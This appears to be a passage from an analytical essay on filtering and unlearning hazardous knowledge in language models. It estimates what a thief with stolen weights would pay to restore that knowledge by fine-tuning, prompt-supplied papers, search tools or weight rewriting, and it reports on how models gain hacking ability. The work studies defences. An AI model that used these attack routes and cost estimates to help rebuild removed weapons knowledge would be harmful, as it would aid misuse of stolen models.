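Other tests gave similar results. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and another model rated answers from the token-filtered models far less correct than those from the unfiltered one. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Scores in the humanities and in sciences other than biology and medicine barely changed.

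A thief would not have to pay 7,000 times over, however. The slowdown describes how little the model learned in pretraining, when medical text was nearly absent. A thief would fine-tune it on medical text and nothing else, and Rathi and Radford tested this too. They counted the tokens needed to bring each model's predictions of medical text level with the unfiltered model's. At 1.8 billion weights, these are the amounts compared with a model treated with RMU:

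| Method | Tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering by loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering by removal | 13 |

Document filtering did much worse in Rathi and Radford's tests than in other studies. Shilov and colleagues needed more than six times as many tokens to restore biology knowledge to a filtered model as to one treated with RMU, and O'Brien and colleagues found a gap of more than ten times in favor of filtering over circuit breaking. The difference is probably due partly to how much hazardous text each filter let through. The word search in *Deep Ignorance* deleted about eight harmless documents for every hazardous one, while Rathi and Radford set their classifier to balance wrong deletions against misses. They also measured recovery by how well the model predicted medical articles, and a model may relearn the style of medical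 prose at a different rate from the facts that an exam requires. Whatever the reason, knowing only that a model was filtered is not enough to estimate how much work a thief would need to restore the knowledge.

Fine-tuning larger models to restore the missing knowledge took a smaller share of the computation spent on pretraining, whether the models had been trained on filtered data or treated with RMU. The share fell faster for RMU, so the advantage of filtering grew with scale. But a developer can't assume that if a model takes a thousand times more computation to train, restoring the knowledge would also take a thousand times more.

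Rathi and Radford warn that the trend in the slowdown could also reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a handful supplied in the prompt. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion weights. The leading commercial models are far larger than that, so the 7,000-fold figure can't be used to predict the effect in them.

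### Giving the knowledge a place of its own

Selective gradient masking, the method by which Shilov and colleagues confine hazardous knowledge to a deletable part of the network, works in four steps.

1. Before training, the developer reserves some of the weights for the hazardous subject.
2. When the model trains on a hazardous document, the program works out how every weight should change, then applies the changes only to the reserved weights.
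3. When the model trains on a harmless document, the program temporarily sets the reserved weights to zero, so that the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The gradient routing method of Cloud and colleagues had the same aim but intervened earlier in the calculation. It blocked the training signal as it passed back through the activations, which also altered the changes to all the other weights. Some hazardous information could still reach weights that the developer meant to keep. Shilov and colleagues let the signal pass through the whole network and discard only the unwanted changes at the end, which disturbs training less and keeps that information out of those weights.

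Unlike filtering, gradient routing may not need complete labels. If a filter misses a document, the whole model learns from it. With gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues found that an ability still became concentrated in the reserved region when they labelled only a limited part of the relevant data. Apparently, a region that already specialises in a subject can absorb more of it from unlabelled text. This would be a considerable advantage for a subject such as biology, where hazardous passages are scattered through ordinary documents.

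Shilov and colleagues apply the method from the start of pretraining, and a recent experiment suggests that starting this early is essential. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge within a model that has already learned it. The model is a "mixture of experts", a network with many parts, called experts, only a few of which process any given token. The method adds new experts, steers the hazardous subject towards them, and then removes them.

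With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP-Bio after the new experts were removed. Masking stops hazardous text from adding to the original experts, but it doesn't remove the knowledge they already contain. The full method also makes the original experts forget and directs hazardous text to the new ones. This left less knowledge behind, but between 30.5 and 36.6 points of WMDP-Bio accuracy remained until a separate clean-up step removed them. Because that step changes a finished model, as unlearning does, the low score afterward is evidence of deletion only if it stays low under the same relearning tests.

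For a developer worried about theft, both masking methods have the same drawback as late unlearning: earlier checkpoints still contain the hazardous knowledge.

### What filtering costs

Filtering takes little compute, but it also removes some knowledge that customers want. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine. At every level of filtering they tried, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, the token filter reduced biology knowledge less than a document filter that suppressed medicine equally well. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter lowered the model's MMLU score by 1.7 points. They caution that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests don't pick up. For example, a model trained without 34 million documents on cells, vaccines and infections could be less helpful to a nurse but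 score just as well on a test of common sense.

Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their labels on 11% of tokens, and filtering became much less effective when they deliberately added a few more errors. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting more text, because a large model can still learn harmless subjects from what remains. But models trained this way did somewhat worse at everything, and a company competing to have the best model may not accept that loss.

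Filters can also miss dangerous text in other languages. O'Brien and colleagues trained on an English collection and searched for mostly English terms. A commercial model learns from text in dozens of languages, and a word list like theirs would miss a virology thesis in Russian unless it were translated. The developer also has to filter every later stage of training. If it uses text written by an older, unfiltered model, as many developers do, some of the deleted knowledge could return.

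Developers must also choose what to filter out before pretraining, since fixing a gap found afterward means retraining or unlearning. Such gaps are hard to foresee: Anthropic's two-step filter failed even though it combined the two classifiers that had done best in testing. A developer can reduce the risk by trying its filter on small models first, but if larger models learn more from the dangerous material it misses, these tests will overstate how well the filter works.

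Adding knowledge back is easier. Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training. They infer that a developer could filter first and later train a second version on the dual-use material, without repeating all of pretraining. This would give approved biologists a capable model at moderate cost, but it would also create a set of weights containing the dangerous knowledge, which the developer had used filtering to avoid.

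Filtering doesn't work for every kind of danger either. O'Brien and colleagues tested a small model whose developers had filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of its training data. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests than the unfiltered version, and prompts full of examples worked better on it than on that version. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime, which a model can learn from almost any text. A filter could keep the details of a pathogen out of a stolen model, but developers couldn't rely on it to stop the model from answering harmful requests.

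Some developers worry that a model trained without dangerous knowledge will be harder to control because it won't recognise dangerous questions. In the medical experiments, this depended on whether the filter removed tokens or documents from the training data. After the models were trained to refuse health questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, which would make it useless as a product.

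### What developers disclose

Rathi and Radford wrote in February 2026, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta, that most frontier developers use basic data filtering as a safety measure. O'Brien and colleagues had already found that the same three companies and Anthropic had publicly mentioned filtering for harmful content, in reports on models such as OpenAI's o3, Meta's Llama 4 and Claude Opus 4. None of these reports stated precisely what the company had removed, how, how much, or how it had checked the result.

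These statements date from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models on sale in late 2026. "Filtering" is also a broad term: a company that deletes a few thousand bomb-making manuals and one that deletes every document with two virology terms could both truthfully claim to do it. In their post, Chen and colleagues give much more detail than any of the product reports, but they tested their filter on a medium-sized model and don't say whether Anthropic uses it for the Claude models it sells.

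Claude Mythos 5.1's high virology score is some indirect evidence that its weights still contain much knowledge of the subject, whatever Anthropic filtered from the training data.

Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because a list of the deleted documents would help a thief restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their list for a similar reason, though they released their models and code. But a developer could publish the share of data it removed, the model's scores with and without the filter, and the results of a fine-tuning attack without naming any documents. Until one does, outsiders cannot tell which of today's closed models lack knowledge that a weapons maker who stole them would need.

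## What it costs a thief to teach the knowledge back

To put the missing knowledge back into a stolen filtered model's weights, a thief needs processors, suitable text and people who can do the training. The attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their own filtered models is the best documented one to base a cost estimate on. It didn't fully restore the knowledge, so its cost is only a starting point for estimating the cost of full recovery.

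### Processors

The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how the weight should change. For 6.9 billion weights and 305 million tokens, that comes to

$$6 \times (6.9\times10^{9}) \times (305\times10^{6}) \approx 1.3\times10^{19}$$

operations, about one part in 1,800 of the computation that went into training the model.

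O'Brien and colleagues paid $476,000 for the computing behind all their pretraining runs. They released models from four separate runs of 500 billion tokens each. At their rate of 15,632 chip-hours per 550 billion tokens, those four runs alone used about 57,000 chip-hours, so they paid at most about $8.40 per chip-hour for H100s, which are slightly older than the chips used in the attack. At that rate the attack's 34 chip-hours would cost $286, and at the $3 an hour assumed earlier for rented processors they would cost $102. A better-organised attack would cost less, since processing the same text at the speed they reached in pretraining would have taken only nine chip-hours.

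The cost for a frontier model depends on its size, how many of its weights are used for each token, and how much text the thief needs. The table shows the cost for a model with 2.8 trillion weights, assuming the chips run as efficiently as they did in the original attack.

| Attack | Chip-hours | Cost at $3 an hour | Cost at $8.40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 6.9 billion weights, 305 million tokens | 34 | $102 | $286 |
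| 2.8 trillion weights, 5% of them active for each token | 690 | $2,100 | $5,800 |
| 2.8 trillion weights, all active | 13,800 | $41,000 | $116,000 |
| 2.8 trillion weights, all active, ten times as much text | 138,000 | $410,000 | $1.2 million |

Training also takes more memory than running a model. The processors must hold the weights, the planned changes to them and running averages of past changes, which typically takes four times as much memory as the weights alone. The 2.8-trillion-weight model needs 70 processors to run at full precision and would need at least 280 to fine-tune this way. With 280, the attack in the third row would take about two days. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning avoids most of the extra memory.

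A pessimistic thief might assume that restoring the knowledge requires repeating the missing part of pretraining. The strong filter deleted about 8.5% of the training documents. If they were of average length, training the 6.9-billion-weight model on all of them would take about 1,330 chip-hours and cost $11,000. If a frontier model cost $500 million to pretrain, repeating 8.5% of that training would cost over $42 million. But probably only about a ninth of the deleted documents were hazardous, and training the frontier model on those alone would cost about $5 million. That is half the budget RAND assumes for a standard state operation, but far more than an amateur could afford.

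No experiment suggests that a thief would have to spend so much. Rathi and Radford found that restoring knowledge took a smaller share of the pretraining computation as models grew. Computation is therefore a small obstacle for a thief who already has the processors to run a frontier model.

### Text

O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get. They infer from the more than $200,000 spent on WMDP that a suitable collection might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time. But Li and colleagues give that figure as the cost of developing 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biology, hacking and chemistry, about $48 a question. The attack trained on existing papers from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, rather than on those questions, so the attacker's expense would be in choosing the papers.

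The argument is stronger for material more dangerous than WMDP's. Li and colleagues distinguish general science, which a model should keep, from the expert knowledge their questions test and from truly hazardous information, such as instructions for producing smallpox, which they kept out of the benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably expect that a collection of truly hazardous texts would take more expertise to assemble. But a filter can delete only what the developer has collected, and developers collect most of their text from the web and from publishers. Most of what a filter removes therefore still exists outside the company, though the thief has to find it among hundreds of millions of other documents.

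An intelligence service can have government scientists collect the text for fine-tuning, and they may already know the literature. A criminal gang would have to hire or coerce a specialist. An amateur could download thousands of papers about viruses without knowing which ones mattered, and it is unclear how much less effective the fine-tuning would be as a result. O'Brien and colleagues say that how the effort spent on a collection affects fine-tuning is not well understood. If a crude collection worked nearly as well as an expert one, having to collect the text would be a weak barrier even against amateurs.

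Another model could write some of the missing material. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the whole collection of papers twice for the experiment with false documents, so producing that much text is practical. The thief would need a model that has knowledge of the subject and will write about it, most likely an open-weight model with its refusals removed. It could be weaker than the stolen model, since it would only supply the facts and the stolen model would do the reasoning. But a model with unreliable knowledge will introduce errors, and a thief without training in biology wouldn't notice them.

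A thief's quickest source of training text would be the developer's own store of filtered-out documents. For the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance*, that store would hold about 47 billion tokens, or roughly 190 gigabytes at four bytes a token. That is much smaller than a frontier model's weights, and a thief could copy it in about four hours at 100 megabits a second. The developer could delete the store after training, but it might want the documents for testing the filter or training the next model. It would also have to guard the filter, because a thief with a copy could run it on a public collection of web pages and find many of the same documents.

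A thief who steals both the weights and the store of filtered-out text would have almost no difficulty getting the text needed to teach the knowledge back, however carefully the developer filtered the training data. Keeping the weights and the store on separate systems, run by different people, would cost little and preserve most of the filter's protection.

### People

Fine-tuning a model with trillions of weights requires engineers who can divide the work among hundreds of processors and recover when some processors fail. People who can already run such a model on their own machines have much of this skill. An amateur who rents access to someone else's copy has little of that skill and may not be able to change the weights at all.

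The engineers also have to choose training settings, such as how much each step changes the weights. If the changes are too small, the model learns slowly, and if they are too large, it loses abilities the thief wanted to keep. Trying ten settings on the small model costs under $3,000, even at the higher price. Ten full attempts on the largest model in the table would cost more than $1 million, but the engineers could stop the bad ones early.

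Judging whether the retraining worked takes knowledge of biology. Even training on false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, so a thief who relied on a public quiz might conclude that the model had recovered its knowledge when it had only become better at quizzes. A biologist could ask it harder questions and check the answers. Not having a biologist would slow a gang of capable hackers more than the price of processors would.

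### Why one filtered model recovers after 100,000 tokens

The *Deep Ignorance* models resisted training on 305 million tokens of hazardous text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report that a filtered model with about a billion weights needed 0.10 million tokens to catch up with an unfiltered one. The two experiments measured different things, so the three-thousandfold difference between these figures is not a direct comparison of how much training a thief would need.

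Glarou and Jaggi tested whether filtering works better when the developer also trains the model against the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical 20% of the training text. While pretraining on the rest, they took one step every 50 steps on the most medical of the removed documents, changing the weights to make the model worse at predicting that text. This suppression adds about 2% to the computation while it is in use.

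They then fine-tuned each finished model on PubMed papers until it matched a model trained on everything at predicting other PubMed papers. The table shows how many million tokens that took.

| Weights | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
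| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Suppression multiplied the resources needed for the attack by 3 in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest, while the protection from filtering alone did not increase with model size. The side effects were modest. In the largest model, suppression harmed performance on biology questions less than token filtering did.

Each training step used about 41,000 tokens, so the largest filtered model caught up after two or three steps. It can't have learned medicine from so little text. It caught up quickly because filtering had barely affected its ability to predict PubMed papers. On average, it gave the correct next token about four-fifths of the probability that the unfiltered model did. Much of a medical paper is ordinary English and standard scientific phrasing, and a model can pick up the style of such papers from a few examples.

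The results on medical questions support this explanation. Glarou and Jaggi scored the 521-million-weight models on how improbable they rated the correct answers, so a higher score is worse. Before the attack, the filtered model scored 1.37 points worse than the unfiltered one. When it had caught up at predicting PubMed papers, it still scored 1.54 points worse, so it had learned to predict medical papers without getting better at answering medical questions.

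O'Brien and colleagues judged recovery by answers to test questions, so their figure is closer to what a thief would want to know. Their subject was also narrower. Ordinary web pages contain a good deal about illness even after filtering, but little about making a virus more dangerous. Their model was nearly seven times as large as Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model and was pretrained on more than 25 times as much text. Their attack used about three thousand times as many tokens as the one that brought Glarou and Jaggi's model level, but as a share of pretraining it was only about 110 times as long. The token counts also aren't equivalent, because Glarou and Jaggi's 0.10 million were enough to reach a target, while O'Brien and colleagues' full attack of 305 million didn't restore the knowledge.

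How good suppression looks also depends on the measure. Before the attack, the suppressed models were far worse at predicting medical text than the filtered ones, so part of the extra fine-tuning went into undoing that damage. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their largest model to 16 million tokens, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with document filtering alone. It no longer did worse than the one with token filtering, although suppression had a ninefold advantage over token filtering by the other measure.

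Training a billion-weight model on even 2.09 million tokens takes only a couple of minutes on one chip, about a thousandth of the computation of O'Brien and colleagues' attack. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that every model reached the target within their budget. They also pretrained each model only once and don't claim that the trend with size continues in larger models or with hazardous subjects. Suppression also requires the developer to keep the most relevant deleted documents available throughout training, which gives a thief more time to find them.

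### Whether the advantage of filtering depends on how the weights are written

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) challenges the *Deep Ignorance* result more directly. It argues that a model can completely lack a piece of knowledge and still learn it very quickly, because the speed of learning depends on more than what the weights contain.

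Two models can give identical answers but learn at different speeds. Suppose one model multiplies its input by two weights, 2 and 6, and another uses the weights 1 and 12. Both multiply the input by 12, but training changes each weight separately. Adding 0.1 to the first weight raises the product by 0.6 in the first model and by 1.2 in the second. Large language models allow similar exchanges between weights, so the same model can exist as many different files that give the same answers but differ in how fast they learn.

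Under Deeb and Roger's strict test, a fact counts as removed only if knowing the weights doesn't help anyone guess it. Equivalent weight files all get the same score on this test, since anyone can convert one into another without losing information. A perfect score could therefore guarantee resistance to 1,000 training steps only if the guarantee held for the equivalent file that learns fastest, because a thief could convert the stolen weights into that file before training.

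Rosati and colleagues then prove that no useful guarantee of this kind is possible, using a model with a single weight, *a*. The input *x* is either 1 or −1, the model outputs *ax*, and the right answer is *x* itself. With *a* at 0 the model outputs 0 every time, which reveals nothing about the right answer. Its error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

and one training step of size 1 moves *a* from 0 to 1, where the error is zero. The model recovers at once because the input already contains the answer and only one connection is missing. A language model that knows ordinary biology might be similarly close to some dangerous facts and far from others. The proof rules out a general guarantee, but it can't tell a developer how close a particular model is.

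To see whether this matters in practice, Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of two models from *Deep Ignorance* without changing their answers. They made the strongly filtered model learn faster and the unfiltered one learn more slowly. They then trained the two original and two rewritten models on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions, four at a time for 293 updates, and tested them on 100 held-out questions. They did this three times, with the training questions in a different order each time. The table gives the average final accuracy and the standard deviation across the three runs.

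| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% ± 1.8 | 60.0% ± 2.2 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5% ± 7.6 | 42.7% ± 5.4 |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% ± 5.0 | 45.3% ± 4.1 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn fast | 69.3% ± 4.4 | 54.0% ± 5.0 |

On the training questions, rewriting closed the whole gap between the filtered model and the original unfiltered one. The held-out questions test knowledge better, because a model can memorise answers it has seen. On those, the gap shrank from 14.7 points to 6, or six questions out of 100, but the error ranges are wide enough that the remaining gap could be larger or close to zero. The ranges also leave out the role of chance in which 100 questions Rosati and colleagues held back, which adds about five points of uncertainty to each score.

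The slowed unfiltered model contained all the knowledge that the filter would have removed, yet after the attack, it scored slightly below the filtered model on the held-out questions. Someone who saw only the results of the attack might have concluded that the unfiltered model was the filtered one.

In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues go further and call the tamper resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured an artefact of how the weights were written. Their experiment doesn't establish that. By their own reasoning, the fair comparison is between the fastest-learning version of each model, but they don't report rewriting the unfiltered model to learn faster, which might have restored the gap.

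They also didn't repeat the original attack, which was much longer and used hazardous papers. Their attack used questions from the test itself, including the guessable ones. Always picking the longest answer gets about the same score on the full test as the filtered model, with its original weights, got on the held-out questions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how the test writers phrase correct answers, which would help as much on held-out questions as on the others.

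The training method also matters. Rosati and colleagues used the simplest one, which applies a single step size to every weight. They say other methods need their own analysis. In a separate experiment on a small model, they found that rewriting the weights had exactly the same effect as changing the step size. An attacker who tried several step sizes, or used a method that adjusts the step size for each weight, might therefore get some of the same benefit without rewriting the weights. This is another reason to distrust results from attacks that used only one setting, such as those of O'Brien and colleagues.

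The effect can be larger for unlearning. Rosati and colleagues trained a very small language model to forget two categories of news story, then rewrote its weights. The model relearned the categories in 25 steps instead of 280, though the researchers compared only one run of each. The same model, without any training on those categories after its general pretraining, learned them in about 75 steps, while a model starting from random weights hadn't learned them after 1,000. General knowledge of English evidently made the categories much faster to learn.

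Computation was already cheap, so saving on it hardly matters to a thief. The possible saving in text matters more. In the held-out results, the filtered model gained about nine points more from the same 1,172 questions after rewriting. Writing that many new questions at $48 each would cost about $56,000, so a method that extracts more from each one weakens the barrier that O'Brien and colleagues give the most weight.

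In their discussion, Rosati and colleagues make the milder claim that their result limits what a developer can guarantee from removal alone, and that filtering and unlearning may still slow an attack. This is compatible with the earlier view of Casper and colleagues, O'Brien among them, that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this onerous. A developer claiming that relearning is onerous should therefore test the version of the model that relearns fastest, among those it can find, with several training methods and step sizes, and publish how hard it tried.

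## What a thief can do without the removed knowledge

A thief may be able to use a stolen model for a dangerous project without fine-tuning it. The thief can paste the missing facts into the prompt or give the model a search tool to look them up, and a strong model may infer some of them from its remaining knowledge. None of this changes the weights, so a model's resistance to fine-tuning doesn't prevent it.

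### Supplying the missing text

O'Brien and colleagues used 1,000 multiple-choice questions to measure the effect of giving models relevant text. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the questions from 1,000 abstracts in the collection of papers used in their fine-tuning attack. Each question had to have a single answer that experts would know without the abstract. For non-experts, the question had to be hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models took the test "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

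The filtered and unfiltered models all did well when given the abstract. Filtered models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, because circuit breaking scrambles a model's activity on hazardous text, whatever its source. When the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, every defence failed. Fine-tuning on unrelated text undoes circuit breaking, so a thief could probably disable it without training on hazardous text, then paste the papers into the prompt.

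The whole collection of papers is small, at about 150 million tokens, or 600 megabytes at four bytes a token. The average paper is about 6,200 tokens long, so a model that accepts a million tokens in a prompt could read 160 papers of that length at once. Reading a paper in a prompt takes about a third of the computation of training on it once, although the thief may have to repeat that computation in each new conversation that uses the paper.

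How much a model can do with a text depends on what it has already learned. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models produced medical terms when the prompt contained some, but almost always misused them. Those models were small and had been trained on very little medical text. The models in the open-book test were larger, lacked knowledge of a narrower subject, and only had to find an answer in an abstract. A frontier model that lacked virology but kept the rest of biology would probably interpret a virology paper much better than any of them, though this is a guess based on models far weaker than current commercial ones.

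### What the model adds to the documents

A search tool finds the documents for the thief. The model writes a query, ordinary software runs it and adds the results to the prompt, and the model answers or searches again. A thief can attach such a tool to a stolen model because the tool is only a program that passes text to and from the model.

O'Brien and colleagues gave each model the right abstract instead of testing it with a live search tool. A model using search would have to find the abstract itself, which may be hard if its training data didn't include the specialist terms, though it could learn them from an introductory article. The search company can also keep a record of the searches, but a thief could avoid that by searching a downloaded collection of documents.

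O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model probably offers limited uplift in these cases, because a person could use the same search tool directly. Their test supports this for simple questions. They designed every question to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, so the model saves that person time but adds little else. The test therefore doesn't measure how much a model helps when having the document isn't enough.

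Much laboratory work is like this. Someone planning an experiment has to choose between methods from different papers and adapt them to the equipment at hand. When a step fails, the paper may not help, because the people who wrote it never had the problem or thought the solution too obvious to print. Scientists call this unwritten know-how "tacit" and mostly learn it by doing experiments. A model could help with planning and troubleshooting by drawing on general biology and reasoning, both of which a filter is meant to leave in place.

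The evidence doesn't show how much of this help would remain after filtering. Claude Mythos 5.1 beat the experts' average on practical virology questions, but its weights contain a good deal of virology, so its score can't separate recall from reasoning. WMDP-Bio scores don't answer the question either. O'Brien and colleagues say the benchmark measures factual knowledge, while real biological risk may depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools.

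A better experiment would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same papers, then compare how well each helped people plan and troubleshoot a harmless procedure. If the filtered model did nearly as well, removal would offer little protection against anyone with access to a library. None of the filtering studies described so far included this comparison. O'Brien and colleagues' reply is therefore convincing for single facts that a person can look up, but unproven for planning and troubleshooting.

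The argument is also weaker when the thief is an amateur rather than a scientist. A virologist knows which paper to look for, but an amateur may not know that a problem exists until an experiment fails. With an unfiltered model, the amateur could have learned of it in advance.

### Facts, skills and inclinations

Developers may want to remove facts, skills or inclinations from a model. A fact is a specific piece of information, such as an organisation's founding year or the temperature at which a protein breaks down. A skill, such as programming, is the ability to handle cases the model has never seen. An inclination is a tendency to behave a certain way, such as rudely.

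Rare scientific facts are the easiest of these to remove. They appear in a small share of documents, which often contain distinctive terms that a program can search for. Most customers never ask about these facts. Many are also hard to deduce. For example, a model can't easily work out which one of thousands of mutations has a particular effect if researchers had to discover it in a laboratory.

Programming knowledge is hard to isolate because it appears in manuals, forums, coursework and millions of programs. Customers also pay for it, so a developer has reason to keep it. General reasoning is even harder to isolate, since a model can pick it up from almost any text containing an argument, calculation or explanation.

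Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related weakness in their filter. They wanted to remove text that makes a model more capable in medicine, but they trained their classifier to recognise text about medicine. Some text improves a model's ability in a subject without mentioning that subject. For example, a statistics textbook might help a model interpret a failed virology experiment, but a virology filter would not delete it.

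Filtering is also a poor way to change a model's inclinations. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on less toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than unfiltered ones. The explanation suggested in those studies is that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to inclinations but not to scientific facts. Whether filtering changes inclinations hardly matters for a stolen model, because a thief can change them cheaply by fine-tuning.

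The facts that are easiest to remove can also be the easiest for a thief to put back, since a single document may contain them. A skill is much harder to supply in a prompt, but removing it would ruin the product. Removal is probably most useful for knowledge between these extremes, such as laboratory know-how spread over hundreds of theses, protocols and forum posts. No single document would restore it, and few customers outside laboratories would miss it. But a filter would have trouble finding this know-how, because each passage looks harmless on its own.

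### Working out what is missing

Deleting every document that states a fact may not stop a model from learning it if other documents imply it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this with five tasks. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones. A city about 340 kilometres from London, 880 from Berlin and 1,050 from Madrid, for example, can only be Paris. The model identified the city as Paris and used this to answer further questions about it, without writing out any reasoning or seeing worked examples in the prompt.

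This is weaker evidence against filtering than it first appears. The model had presumably learned about Paris and its location in pretraining, so it only had to recognise which familiar city fitted the distances. A filtered model would have to infer something that was not in its training data. The fine-tuning text also consisted entirely of clues, whereas in pretraining the clues to a dangerous fact would be spread among hundreds of millions of unrelated documents.

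Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on the names of fictitious chatbots and descriptions of how they behaved, but on no conversations with them. The model could not have known about these chatbots beforehand. When given sample answers typical of one chatbot, it could identify the chatbot in at least one case. That success rate is modest, and the descriptions explicitly linked each name to its behaviour.

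They also found that GPT-4o took on more of a chatbot's characteristic behaviour during later training if it had already read a description of that behaviour. Similarly, if a filter deleted the instructions for a procedure but left descriptions of what it does, a thief might need less text to reteach the model the procedure. An experiment on chatbots is not enough to infer this with confidence.

*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) tested whether models could combine facts from their training to infer a new one. All the models had only limited success, even when the related facts were next to each other in the training text. They did the same reasoning easily when the facts were in the prompt. A thief who has the documents may therefore get better results by pasting them into the prompt than by training the model on them.

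These models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones often write out long reasoning before they answer, so they can recall several facts and combine them in the text. This might overcome part of the limit, but only for facts that follow from knowledge in the model.

It is unclear whether larger models are better at reconstructing the knowledge that a filter removes. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew. If the larger models had been reconstructing the missing medical knowledge from the remaining text, the gap between them and unfiltered models should have narrowed. But all of these models were tiny by commercial standards.

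Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still be useful even if the trend reverses in much more capable models, because such a model would have to reason at length about the missing subject, which would give the developer's classifiers more text to check. The extra text wouldn't help after a theft, because the thief wouldn't be running the classifiers.

### Why removal offers little cover against hacking

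Hacking ability is a leading concern about frontier models in 2026, and most of it is skill. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried by the ability of its model Mythos Preview to turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an exploit, then combine these into a complete attack. Anthropic had the model search for flaws that nobody had reported. Filtering can't remove information about such flaws because no document describes them.

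The filtering studies discussed earlier covered biology, medicine and weapons of mass destruction, so evidence on removing hacking knowledge comes mainly from unlearning. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes training a model to do badly on WMDP's questions about offensive hacking while still answering general computing questions. Hacking scores fell greatly, with little loss of general knowledge or related computing knowledge. The test was multiple-choice, so it measured whether the model could recognise correct answers rather than whether it could attack a real program.

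Some unlearning methods do much more damage. In *AGT^AO* (2026), one method cut a small model's computer science score from 50.0 to 15.0. Guessing on a four-option test gives 25, so the model had probably stopped answering such questions properly. The paper's proposed method left the score at 51.0.

One example of this knowledge in the same paper is that Windows does not create an old, easily cracked type of password record when the password is longer than 15 characters. After one kind of unlearning, the model declined to answer and then gave the password length in brackets. Removing the fact completely would do little to limit an attacker and would make the model less useful to someone setting a company's password rules.

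Removing the ability to hack may harm a model's ordinary programming more than test scores suggest. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) examines existing unlearning methods on programming tasks and concludes that they make models practically unusable for writing code. The paper promotes its own method, so its verdict on the others calls for some caution. But its intended uses, such as removing copyrighted code, are narrower than removing the ability to hack and so should be easier.

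Anthropic has tried gentler measures on commercial models. When it trained Claude Opus 4.7, it experimented with reducing certain hacking abilities while improving the rest, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking and better overall. The effort may have held hacking ability steady, but outsiders can't tell how much difference it made without a normally trained Opus 4.7 for comparison.

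Anthropic deliberately left hacking tasks out of training for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The model still improved substantially at them because it had become more capable in general, according to Anthropic's announcement, quoted by the software developer Willison. Leaving the tasks out did not obviously harm ordinary programming, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* claims the best results yet on some coding tests.

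The size of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is the strongest evidence that developers can't keep hacking ability out of a model merely by not teaching it. Anthropic had avoided training either model on hacking tasks. In one test, models had 250 attempts to turn known Firefox crashes into working exploits. Opus 4.8 succeeded 22 times and Opus 5 succeeded 131 times, according to onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*.

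Opus 5 was still well behind Claude Mythos 5, which succeeded 221 times. In a second test, on open-source programs, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time and Mythos 5 80%, but Opus 5 produced working exploits for only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5, Quartz (2026) reports. Leaving out hacking tasks might therefore make a model worse at writing exploits, the more dangerous stage of an attack, even if it doesn't stop the model from finding flaws.

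The comparison can't establish that, because the two models differ in more than their exposure to hacking tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic hadn't trained Mythos Preview on security tasks either, and that its abilities came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic explains Claude Sonnet 5's more modest hacking ability in a similar way. If general training can produce the ability to write exploits, some or all of Opus 5's shortfall may come from its being less capable overall.

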